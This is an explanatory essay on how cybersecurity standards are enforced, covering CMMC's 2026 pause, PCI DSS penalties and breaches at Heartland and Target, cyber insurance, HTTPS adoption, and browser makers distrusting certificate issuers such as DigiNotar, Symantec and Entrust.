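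The duty reached suppliers through their contracts. Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2025), the contracting officer writes the required level into the contract, and subcontractors must file their own results and affirmations. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt. *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*, a guide by Feder, Grilli and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, gives an estimate of 338,000 affected entities, including 230,000 small businesses.

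The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Third-party certification was to follow a year later, and the programme was to cover all relevant contracts by November 2028. The supply of assessors was in doubt. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025 and found that the department had not documented how it would cope with a shortage. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

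By August 2026 the Cyber AB reported more than 110 assessment firms and about 2,000 contractors certified since early 2025. If 78,085 suppliers had needed a new certificate every three years, assessors would have had to complete about 26,000 assessments a year, or nearly one per firm every working day. The Cyber AB maintained that capacity was growing fast enough to meet the need by the end of 2028, but this would have required certifying contractors much faster than the programme had so far.

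On 13 July 2026, the War Department suspended the third-party phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), four months before it was due. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses, in a statement that appears in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. A task force had 60 days to review the whole programme. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, notes that the review sought industry's views on making better use of self-attestation, the method whose failure had led to CMMC.

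More than 1,100 responses arrived, running to over 10,000 pages. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to Davies, over half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. Most of the people with a reason to respond were paying for the programme, so this is weak evidence of whether it was making information safer. Davies also criticised CMMC because an assessment describes a company's security on one day, while attacks keep changing. Davies's other criticism was that CMMC protects information but not factory machinery, although an attack that stopped a production line could also hurt the armed forces.

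The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, still enforces the 110 requirements through self-assessments and selected government inspections. A supplier that fails to meet some of them can get a conditional status but must fix the gaps within 180 days. The law firm Troutman (2026) advised contractors to expect amendments removing third-party certification from contracts that already required it. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems.

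Some suppliers have continued anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents had a level 2 certificate or were working towards one. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments, and its respondents may be keener on certification than the average supplier. Still, a company that has paid for most of the work has reason to finish it, particularly if it expects the requirement to return.

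CMMC and FIPS 140 both depended on federal purchasing, but they distributed the cost differently. An encryption vendor can spread the cost of one FIPS 140 certificate over many sales, while CMMC requires every supplier that handles the information it protects to pay, even if the supplier has only one small defence contract. About three-quarters of the companies in the defence supply chain are small, and the US Department of Defense needs what they make. Turning many of them away would harm the department, so its threat to do so was less believable.

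### The Cybersecurity Framework in court

NIST's most widely known security document was meant to be voluntary for companies. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to lead work on a framework for reducing cyber risk to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. NIST published the first version of the Cybersecurity Framework a year later. It groups desirable outcomes under broad functions, such as protecting systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them. A company describes which outcomes it achieves now, decides which it wants to achieve and plans how to close the gap. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

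NIST's framework is voluntary, but it has still gained legal effect. An executive order in 2017 required federal agencies to use it. Schoemaker argues that the government's buying power helped make NIST's approach a "de facto standard" around the world. Defence contracts, however, bind suppliers to a more specific NIST document with 110 requirements. Companies can also write the framework into contracts with their own suppliers, which lets them enforce it.

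Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives businesses a defence when someone sues them over a data breach. A business qualifies if it has and follows a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The first three of the six frameworks on the law's general list are NIST documents. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021, though Connecticut's protects businesses only from punitive damages.

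Ohio does not require businesses to use the framework or fine those that ignore it, but a business that ignores it gives up a legal defence it might need later. No assessor checks conformity beforehand. Only after a breach does a judge decide whether the company's programme was close enough to the framework, which lets companies set their own targets.

Choi thinks this is a poor basis for deciding who is liable. NIST tried to write uniform software standards in the 1970s and 1980s but largely failed. A standard took about three years to develop, or five when NIST worked with an industry body, and good practice differed too much between software projects. In Choi's account, NIST responded by turning to frameworks that avoid concrete measures and allow a wide range of practices. Legislators then treated these frameworks as traditional standards because of NIST's reputation for precise measurement.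 A law that adopts such a framework appears to set one standard of care but in effect lets companies govern themselves.

Choi cites a less worried legal scholar, William McGeveran, who thinks NIST's framework and the main industry standards are compatible because experts broadly agree on the core of good security. If so, a court could at least recognise a company that had done almost nothing. But Choi also cites Charlotte Tschider, who points out that the framework's flexibility makes it very difficult for courts to judge whether a company's practices were reasonable.

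The survival of FIPS 140 limits the reach of Choi's argument. A laboratory can check whether a cryptographic module encrypts a known message correctly because the module has a boundary and a defined job, whereas a company's overall security has no fixed boundary or single correct result. Uniform federal standards may therefore work for narrow technical functions even if Choi is right about software development in general. This also suggests the Ohio law would be easier to apply if it named specific measures, though the list would need regular updating.

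### A voluntary label and a compulsory law

Consumers who buy internet-connected cameras or baby monitors have less power to demand security than a federal agency does. The United States tried to help them with a label, while the European Union passed a law.

The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for the US Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024. Makers of wireless consumer devices could apply to put a shield-shaped logo on the packaging, with a code that buyers could scan for details such as how long the maker would provide security updates. To qualify, a device had to pass tests at an accredited laboratory, and a label administrator had to approve the application. The commission chose UL Solutions as lead administrator. The company grew out of a laboratory that American insurers set up in 1894. The White House launched the label in January 2025.

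The programme soon stalled. In June 2025 the commission began investigating UL Solutions over its ties to China, and in December the company withdrew from its role. No labelled product had reached the shops by then, so a maker that waited was at no disadvantage to its competitors.

Executive orders by President Biden in January 2025 and President Trump in June called for federal purchasing rules that would require vendors of consumer devices to put the label on their products from 4 January 2027. The rules would have made a voluntary label a condition of selling to the federal government. They depended on a working system for issuing labels, which the commission did not have at the end of 2025.

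The EU's Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024 and covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. The maker must then provide security updates for as long as the product is expected to be in use, normally at least five years. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they sell there. A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can order its product off the market.

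The Act is compulsory, but it does not usually require certification. Makers of ordinary products assess their own, and the European Commission expected this to cover about 90% of products. Makers of password managers and web browsers can also assess their own if they follow approved European standards. Firewalls need an outside assessor, and the Commission can require a certificate under the EU's Common Criteria scheme for a few critical products, such as smart cards. The American label was voluntary but required independent testing of every participating product.

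Self-assessment lets the Act cover a vast number of products without the shortage of assessors that threatened CMMC, but it also exposes the Act to the weakness found in the 2019 defence audit. European regulators can inspect products and demand the maker's technical documents, so the result will depend heavily on how often they do.

The law gives companies three years to prepare. From 11 September 2026, makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products already sold, and must send a first warning within 24 hours. The design and update requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The cost of compliance and authorities' willingness to remove a popular product from sale will be clearer after that date.

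## Standards enforced by contract and insurance

Visa and Mastercard can use contracts to stop a shop from taking cards, though they cannot make laws as the EU can. Any business that stores, processes or transmits card data, including a shop that takes cards, must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. The standard dates from 2004 and groups its rules under twelve requirements. A business must, for example, encrypt card numbers sent over the internet, limit access to staff who need it, and test its systems regularly.

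The card industry had its own financial reasons to write such rules. Cardholders rarely pay for fraud on their cards, as *PCIDSS and the Legal Framework for Security* points out, so most of the cost falls on others in the payment system. A shop that stores card numbers carelessly can cause losses for banks it has never dealt with.

### From the card network to the shop

A merchant normally has a contract with a bank that handles its card payments, called the acquirer, and the acquirer has a contract with the card network. CU Times' *Merchant Tries to Do End-Run Around Its Data Breach Obligation* (2023) explains that the acquirer becomes responsible for its merchants' compliance by agreeing to the network's rules. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network charges the acquirer, which can recover the money under its own contract with the merchant. In 2023, a US appeals court ruled in a case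 involving the restaurant company Landry's that merchants can be required to reimburse financial institutions for the costs of a data breach. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies set up in 2006 to maintain the standard, does not enforce it.

How much proof a merchant must provide depends on how many card payments it takes. The levels below come from Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*.

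| Level | Mastercard transactions a year | Evidence required each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full assessment and report |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire; some versions also need a qualified assessor |
| 3 | More than 20,000 online, up to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire, which the acquirer reviews |
| 4 | All other merchants | Self-assessment questionnaire, which Mastercard does not ask to see |

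PCI DSS therefore relies heavily on self-attestation. Even at level 1, the assessor can be a specially certified employee of the merchant, and Mastercard also accepts a report signed by one of the merchant's executives. The banks face lighter checks than large merchants do. Mastercard's security rulebook, the *SPME Manual*, requires them to follow either PCI DSS or another standard, ISO 27001, but does not require them to prove that they do.

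Mastercard can charge an acquirer up to $25,000 for a large merchant's first violation in a calendar year, rising to $200,000 for the fourth. All four would come to $375,000, which a retailer with more than six million card sales a year could probably afford. Losing the ability to take cards would be much worse. LexisNexis' *Payment Card Industry Regulations Unknown and Misunderstood Risks of Non Compliance Abound* (2013) mentions a bank that threatened to cut off a chain's card payments and put cash machines in all its stores. The acquirer can also hold back the merchant's money after a breach, which may leave a small shop unable to buy stock.

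After a breach, Mastercard can also require an independent forensic investigation to begin within 72 hours. It can charge up to $100,000 for each PCI requirement that the merchant violated, and make the acquirer reimburse the banks that issued the stolen cards. The merchant has 180 days to prove full compliance and may have to meet level 1 requirements from then on, whatever its size. SC Magazine's *The legal implications of the PCI data security standard* compares the arrangement to "a law without courts or regulators". Mastercard decides who was responsible, and its rules generally allow no internal appeal.

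In practice, enforcement depends heavily on the acquirer, which earns money from the merchant it is supposed to discipline. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, argue that acquirers avoid severe penalties for fear of losing clients. They recommend an independent supervisor and public disclosure of which merchants comply. The networks have also been lenient. Digital Transactions obtained a Visa bulletin, apparently from 2014, when the standard was already ten years old. It said Visa would start charging for large merchants that did not comply, but only for those without a plan to fix the problem.

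Park and Hastings also argue that stronger penalties improve compliance, but their comparison doesn't support this. They put compliance with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, at 92%, which they calculate by dividing the number of penalties by the number of organisations, multiplying by 10,000 and subtracting the result from one. By this method, compliance would be 100% under a regulator that never penalised anyone. Their 70% for the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive is a forecast of how many member states would have written it into national law, and doesn't measure how many companies comply. Their point about the acquirer's conflict of interest doesn't rely on these numbers.

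### Compliance between assessments

The PCI DSS figure in that comparison comes from Verizon, whose consultants assess companies against the standard. Verizon counts how many companies have every required control in place at an interim check, some months before the yearly assessment. Based on failure rates published by Digital Transactions, only 7.5% passed in Verizon's 2013 report and 20% in its 2015 report. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* puts the share at 55.4% in 2016, its peak, then 27.9% in 2019, 43.4% in 2020 and 14.3% in 2023. Verizon attributes the drop after 2020 partly to the work of moving to a new version of the standard.

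These figures make companies look less secure than they probably were. A company fails if it is missing a single control, and in 2023 assessors found only 4.5% of controls missing on average. The samples are also small. Verizon's *Methodology* lists 173 assessments for 2020, and the percentages for 2022 and 2023 fit groups of about 34 and 63 companies. If those sizes are right, the latest drop was from 11 of 34 companies to 9 of 63.

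Still, nearly all of these companies had passed an earlier assessment, which means many had let controls lapse. Verizon thinks some companies attend to their controls only when the yearly assessment approaches. Regular security testing was the requirement they most often failed to keep up, and fewer than half had it fully in place in 2023. According to Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019), when the standard came out in 2004, people expected companies to reach lasting compliance within about five years.

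### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, then the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States, passed its PCI assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that malware had infected its processing systems, potentially exposing millions of cardholders. Visa removed Heartland from its public list of compliant service providers but let it keep processing payments under strict conditions. Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) reports that Heartland was compliant again by 1 May and that Visa agreed to relist it three days later. Heartland later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

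Removal from the list seems to have worked as a penalty, since Heartland regained its status within a few months. But Visa did not impose its most severe penalty, expulsion, which would also have disrupted the many merchants that relied on Heartland to process their payments.

Visa answered the obvious criticism by saying that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of the breach. The blogger Dissent (2009), in *Pointer*, repeated this claim under a headline asking whether it was revisionist history. Electronic Payments International suggested that Visa might have removed Heartland from the list mainly to protect itself in future lawsuits. At a congressional hearing that March, Representative Yvette Clarke said that the standard was not worthless but that complying with it was not enough to keep a company secure.

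The retailer Target had a similar experience four years later. Its chief financial officer told the Senate that the security firm Trustwave had certified Target as compliant on 20 September 2013 (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). An intruder used a supplier's stolen login details to get into Target's network and put malware on its cash registers. The malware copied card data from the magnetic stripe before Target's system encrypted it. Between 27 November and 18 December, the intruder took the details of about 40 million cards.

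Target (2014) expected to record $148 million in breach-related expenses for a single quarter, including claims by the card networks. This is almost 400 times Mastercard's maximum yearly fines for one merchant ($375,000). The possible cost of a breach gives a large retailer a much stronger reason to protect card data than the fines do, if its managers think a breach is likely.

Visa's claim about breached companies is difficult to test. After a breach, an investigator needs to find only one missing control to call the company non-compliant, and Verizon's figures suggest most companies have at least one. In a year when 14% of companies are fully compliant, most breached companies would be non-compliant even if the standard gave no protection. Verizon offered somewhat better evidence in 2017. None of the breached companies it had investigated was fully compliant, and as a group they did worse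 on ten of the twelve requirements. Even so, an investigator who knows a breach happened will probably search harder than an assessor on a routine visit.

The finding also affects who pays, because Visa and Mastercard can both waive charges if the company was compliant when the breach happened. If it is found non-compliant, the merchant and its bank must pay the charges. Even if Visa is right, the certificates were of limited use to anyone who relied on them, since Heartland's would have gone out of date within months and Target's, if the same explanation applies, within ten weeks.

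Retailers thought the card networks were trying to fix the wrong problem. At the 2009 hearing, David Hogan of the National Retail Federation argued that card companies should stop requiring merchants to store card data, because the data would be easier to protect in a few secure places than in millions of shops (Retail IT Insights, *NRF Calls PCI Standards 'Elaborate Patch'*).

The networks have since moved some way in this direction. Chip cards are harder to counterfeit from stolen data, and other technology can replace the card number with a substitute of little use to a thief. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* excuses eligible merchants from proving compliance if at least 75% of their transactions use chip terminals or certain other protective technology. Mastercard has a similar exemption, but its merchants must still follow the standard. These exemptions suggest that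 the networks care more about reducing fraud than about certification, and will waive some of the paperwork when a technical change reduces fraud more effectively.

### Reports for large customers

Large business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, because there is no card network to set common rules for these purchases.

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a supplier's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add other subjects, such as privacy or availability. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and any failures.

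ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company identifies its risks, decides what to do about each, and records which of the standard's listed controls it uses and why. An auditor checks that the company follows this process in practice, usually returns every year, and repeats the full assessment every three years. The company's customers normally receive a short certificate with much less detail than a SOC 2 report.

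A bank hiring a payroll service can't inspect every supplier it uses, and the payroll company can't host inspectors from every customer. Instead, the supplier can give all its customers the same report. The report has force because the bank's purchasing department can refuse to sign a contract without it. According to *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026), once the supplier hands over the report, everyone tends to relax and move on.

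When a bank checks only that a payroll company has an audit report, it removes most of the pressure on the report's quality. The payroll company chooses and pays the auditor. A thorough audit costs more, takes longer and may reveal problems that the company would have to show its customers, and the company can win the contract just as easily with a careless one. If someone at the bank read the report, they might notice that the audit left out the system that holds the salary data, or that former employees could still log in.

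The bank has a reason to care, because its own employees' data is at risk. But the person who files the report is unlikely to bear the loss, and having the report on file helps show that they followed procedure. Chio blames the problem partly on software companies that promise to cut months of audit preparation to days. One of them, Delve, has been accused of fabricating reports, which it denies. Chio runs a company that sells tools for managing supplier risk and so stands to gain from such doubts, but the argument about incentives holds without the Delve case.

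### Fire insurers and cyber insurers

The American insurers who backed the lightbulb-testing laboratory had a more direct interest in good tests, because they paid for fire damage. William Merrill, an electrical inspector, worked at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, where about 160,000 electric bulbs lit the grounds. He then opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees and $350 of equipment, and ran its first test on 24 March 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association funded the laboratory, which grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

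Joint funding made sense for the insurers. An insurer that paid for tests on its own would have helped its competitors, who could have used the results for free. If all the insurers relied on the same laboratory, a building owner also couldn't easily escape the laboratory's standards by changing insurers.

The insurers' interests did not guarantee good standards, however. *Assurance and Sustainability* notes that laboratories of this kind get much of their income from testing fees, and that their standards can fall behind new attacks. In 2000 a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but ignored bumping, in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key to make the pins jump. By 2010 better tools had made bumping a major threat. Insurance laboratories in Germany and some other countries have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved. *Assurance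 and Sustainability* says that American laboratories seem reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

Cyber insurers mostly influence security through the application form. They commonly ask whether a company requires a second proof of identity for email and remote access, keeps backups that an intruder can't reach, runs software that detects attacks, and installs security updates promptly. Many insurers became stricter after heavy ransomware losses around 2020 and 2021. A company with poor answers may pay more or be refused coverage. Some insurers also scan an applicant's internet-facing systems, but they rely on the applicant's word for much of the rest.

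A company that gives a false answer on an insurance application can lose its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated on its application how much it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity. The company agreed to the cancellation. The risk of losing coverage gives applicants a good reason to answer truthfully, but the insurer may not check their answers until after an attack.

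### When an insurer can enforce a standard

To enforce a standard well, an insurer needs to know which controls reduce losses. This was easier to learn for electrical fires than for cyberattacks. A badly insulated wire is dangerous in much the same way in every building, so a good test remains useful for years, whereas attackers change their methods when defences improve. To learn from a cyber claim, the insurer must find out how the attacker got in. It must also know which controls similar companies without claims had in place, or it can't tell whether a missing control made a difference.

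Card networks have an advantage over cyber insurers because they can see fraud across many banks and merchants. Visa and Mastercard alerted Heartland to its breach before the company announced it, according to Electronic Payments International. A cyber insurer sees only its own customers' claims, unless insurers share their records.

The insurer must also gain enough from preventing losses. Cyber policies usually last a year, so if a customer makes an expensive improvement and then changes insurers, a competitor gets much of the benefit. An insurer that asks for more than its rivals may also lose the customer, especially when cover is cheap and easy to find. And a policy may cover only part of the loss. Target expected insurance to cover $38 million of its $148 million in quarterly breach expenses. An insurer that has capped its payout has less reason to pay for a careful inspection, and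 can raise the price for higher risk instead.

Insurers are therefore most likely to enforce a standard when they have many comparable claims, can check the controls cheaply and would bear a large share of the loss. It also helps if competing insurers ask for the same controls. The early fire insurers met these conditions better than cyber insurers do, mainly because they acted together.

### Bearing the loss and refusing business

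Card networks, large software customers and insurers can refuse to deal with a company that ignores a standard, and they or their members could lose money if its security fails. How strictly they enforce the standard depends on what they would lose by refusing. An acquirer, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments, loses fees when it drops the merchant, and its contract lets it pass on much of the cost of a breach, so it has reason to be lenient until one happens. A software customer can often switch suppliers, but that option is of little use if it never reads the supplier's security report.

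A company's size also affects how hard it is to exclude. A bank can easily stop serving one small shop, but Mastercard doesn't ask such shops for proof of compliance. Heartland had to undergo a yearly assessment, and a failure there could expose millions of cardholders, but Visa kept it in the system because so many merchants depended on it. Similarly, the US Defense Department needed its suppliers too much to turn many of them away.

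## Open specifications and the platforms that enforce them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no contracts with the companies that use its protocols, so it can't fine them or cut them off as a card network can. It publishes specifications that anyone may follow or ignore. Some are now harder to ignore than most federal standards, while others still have few users after twenty years. The successful ones usually had help from a government, or from a company that controlled widely used software and put those who ignored them at a disadvantage.

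### Working code and official committees

TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, beat the official alternative, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), partly because of how each was developed. Bucknall and colleagues explain that engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) tried out each protocol and revised the specification as they learned, a method one of them summed up in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". OSI's committees of national delegations wanted a complete specification before anyone built anything. They had to reconcile so many competing interests that the specification became extremely complex, and vendors struggled to make products that worked together.

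TCP/IP, which had working code, won out over the OSI standards written by committees, helped by an order. The US Defense Department's ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, permanently disabled its older protocol on 1 January 1983, so anyone who wanted to stay connected had to use TCP/IP. Some of the committees' work survived, including X.509, the OSI format for the digital certificates that secure websites today.

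TCP/IP had no way to verify the sender's address on a message, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted machine. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-replicating program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. Engineers then had to add security to a system that many people already used and were satisfied with.

### How the web became encrypted

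HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, originally sent everything in readable form, so anyone along the route could read or alter it. In the 1990s, the browser company Netscape developed a way to encrypt the connection. The IETF adopted it and in 2000 standardised its use with HTTP, known as HTTPS.

To use HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a file in which an issuer vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to the site's domain name. It is much narrower than the certificates in earlier chapters because the issuer doesn't assess whether the site is secure or honest.

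For years, websites used HTTPS mostly for financial transactions, where card-industry rules required it. As late as 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, half of the most popular websites used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all. Certificates cost money, even knowledgeable administrators found them hard to install, and sites faced almost no penalty for going without HTTPS.

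Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer that opened to the public in late 2015, removed much of the cost by giving certificates away. Software on the website's server can request and renew them automatically. But *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54% of the domains that had obtained one of these certificates were using it. Some of the domains that did use one were malware sites or imitations of well-known addresses, whose owners could get certificates because they controlled the domain names.

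The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Browser makers then began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites, and from July 2018 Google's Chrome labelled every such page "Not secure". If a shop had seen no reason to adopt HTTPS, its customers now saw a warning when they visited its site.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The share of websites using HTTPS would be lower, because people spend much of their time on a few large sites.

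The free certificates, the mandate and the warnings overlapped, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. The federal mandate probably mattered least by itself. In 2008 the White House budget office ordered agencies to adopt another security protocol, DNSSEC, and few organisations outside government followed. Free certificates and warnings complemented each other, because the certificates made the change cheap and the warnings gave site owners a reason to make it. The timing also mattered, because if browsers had shown strong warnings in 2000, users would have seen them almost everywhere and small sites would have had to pay to remove them.

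Chrome's developers have since made the penalty stricter. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues report in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that in October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before making an unencrypted connection. Many users had overlooked the old label, and it appeared only after their data was exposed. It also did not appear when some sites briefly used an unencrypted connection before redirecting visitors to a secure page.

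Google could take this step because few sites were left that would trigger the warning. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. The new default also exempts private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Many networks use the same private addresses, so no certificate issuer can establish who owns one.

### IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI

Other internet specifications have spread much more slowly. The adoption rates below are Bucknall and colleagues' figures for 2026, except the one for HTTPS.

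| Specification | Purpose | Published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts connections to websites | 2000 | 95–99% of Chrome page loads around 2020 |
| IPv6 | Provides far more internet addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users |
| RPKI | Lets networks check who may announce a route to a block of addresses | 2012 | About 50%, reached only recently |
| DNSSEC | Adds signatures to the directory that turns domain names into addresses | 2005 | Below 10% |

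The technology works in each case, but early adopters take on extra work before they get much benefit. IPv6 isn't compatible with the older version, so a company that adopts it usually has to run both. DNSSEC protects a visitor only if the domain's owner signs its directory entries and the visitor's side checks the signatures.

HTTPS was easier to adopt. Once browsers supported it, a single website could protect its visitors without waiting for other sites. Browser makers could also see which sites had not adopted it and warn their visitors. No company has a comparable position between all the world's network operators.

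RPKI is newer than DNSSEC but has spread further, perhaps because some large carriers enforce it. In 2019, AT&T began rejecting routes that failed the RPKI check, and other carriers did the same. A network that announces an invalid route to such a carrier can lose traffic, whereas a company that doesn't sign its domain with DNSSEC probably won't notice any difference.

### How browsers decide which issuers to trust

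HTTPS protects users only if the issuers of website certificates do their job. A browser or operating system comes with a list of the issuers it trusts, identified by their master certificates, or roots. As Korzhitskii and Carlsson explain in *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (2020), such a list typically contains hundreds of roots, each of which can issue a certificate for any domain. A bank can choose its issuer carefully and still be at risk, because another, careless issuer could give a criminal a certificate in the bank's name.

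The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, writes the common rules, called the Baseline Requirements. They specify, for instance, how an issuer must check that an applicant controls a domain and how soon it must cancel a faulty certificate. The Forum has voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days, according to *Certificate Lifecycle Management*, a page by the Indian issuer eMudhra.

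Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, not the Forum, decide which issuers their browsers and other software trust. Their rules for choosing issuers, called root programmes, all require issuers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) mentions EY and PwC among the accounting firms that conduct these audits.

Each root programme can also add its own rules. In July 2026, Google told the Spanish issuer Firmaprofesional that some of its certificates broke Chrome's rule that issuers keep a separate set of certificates for websites, according to clopez (2026), in *Firmaprofesional*. DigiCert, one of the largest issuers, has reorganised its roots to meet such requirements.

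Audits are occasional, but outsiders can monitor issuers daily. After several issuers gave out certificates they should not have, Google created public logs called Certificate Transparency. An issuer submits each new certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without one. If an issuer gives a stranger a certificate for a company's domain, the company can find it in the log and demand that the issuer cancel it. *F-PKI* (2021) points out that the logs can expose a wrongful certificate but don't prevent it from being issued. Someone must also be watching the logs, and an attacker may use the certificate before anyone notices it.

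### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, after a break-in that it had tried to handle alone. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) traces the intruder's path from the company's web servers on 17 June 2011 to its issuing servers on 1 July. The intruder issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. A routine check exposed the problem nine days later, and DigiNotar cancelled the fraudulent certificates it could find but missed one for Google's domains.

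Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. The attack became public on 28 August, after a Gmail user reported a warning in Chrome, which had an extra check for Google's own sites. The investigators found that the intruder had compromised all eight issuing servers. They identified 531 fraudulent certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs.

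Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing the company completely. DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the fraudulent certificates, nobody knew how many there were, and attackers were already using them. When another issuer, Comodo, was broken into earlier that year, it reported the attack immediately, and Mozilla blocked only the bad certificates. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla initially exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued for government services. The government then audited the company and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the attack became public.

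DigiNotar had passed an audit and held an audit certificate less than a year old. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes PwC as DigiNotar's auditor for much of its certificate work. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, Schultze (2011) asked on Mozilla's mailing list whether Mozilla would still accept PwC's audit reports. Mozilla's representative replied that this was undecided. Others on the list pointed out that the auditor might have done poor work, DigiNotar might have hidden something, or a company with serious weaknesses might be able to pass a proper audit. They could not tell which, because issuers published only a short statement of the result.

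Symantec was a far larger issuer, with brands such as VeriSign and GeoTrust, so browser makers could not remove it at once without breaking many websites. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems there. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's oldest certificates in April 2018 and the rest of its old system that October. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the plan as a consensus among browser makers. Symantec decided to sell the business to DigiCert instead of building a new system.

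Google stopped trusting new Entrust certificates because of the company's compliance record, not a break-in. In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust's chief executive replied that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. This may be true of the individual failures, but Google was judging whether it could rely on the company in future. From 12 November, Chrome rejected new Entrust certificates but kept accepting those already in use. DigiCert, a competitor offering to take on Entrust's customers, reports that Apple and Mozilla set their own cut-off dates within three weeks of Chrome's.

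Google has continued to remove issuers. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* describes Google's 2025 decision to stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and NetLock in Hungary.

Browser makers can also act much faster in an emergency. On 17 October 2026 a researcher told them that eMudhra had generated the keys behind eight of its issuing certificates with too little randomness. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says this allowed anyone to impersonate any website. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates that day, Apple two days later and Microsoft a day after that. Some other software did not receive such blocks automatically, so it remained exposed until users updated it.

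### Why removal works, and who controls it

Visa kept Heartland in its payment system after a huge breach because too many merchants depended on the company. Browser makers can be stricter because a website can usually get an equivalent certificate from another issuer. They can also reject only an issuer's new certificates, as they did with Entrust, which gives websites until their old ones expire to switch. The issuer has little left to sell to public websites if its new certificates trigger a full-page warning for most visitors.

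Browser makers also have less reason to be lenient than a merchant's bank, because they do not depend on certificate issuers' fees and their users would blame them for an attack. They can impose the penalty through their own software without going to court. Public incident reports and certificate logs make it harder for an issuer to deny what happened.

Innocent customers still suffer some of the disruption. Mozilla's *eMudhra* records that people reported two Indian government websites would not load after the eMudhra block. In 2026, CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* told users of the Czech academic network to replace certificates because the issuer, HARICA, had broken its own stated policy. The Forum's rules allowed five days to cancel those certificates.

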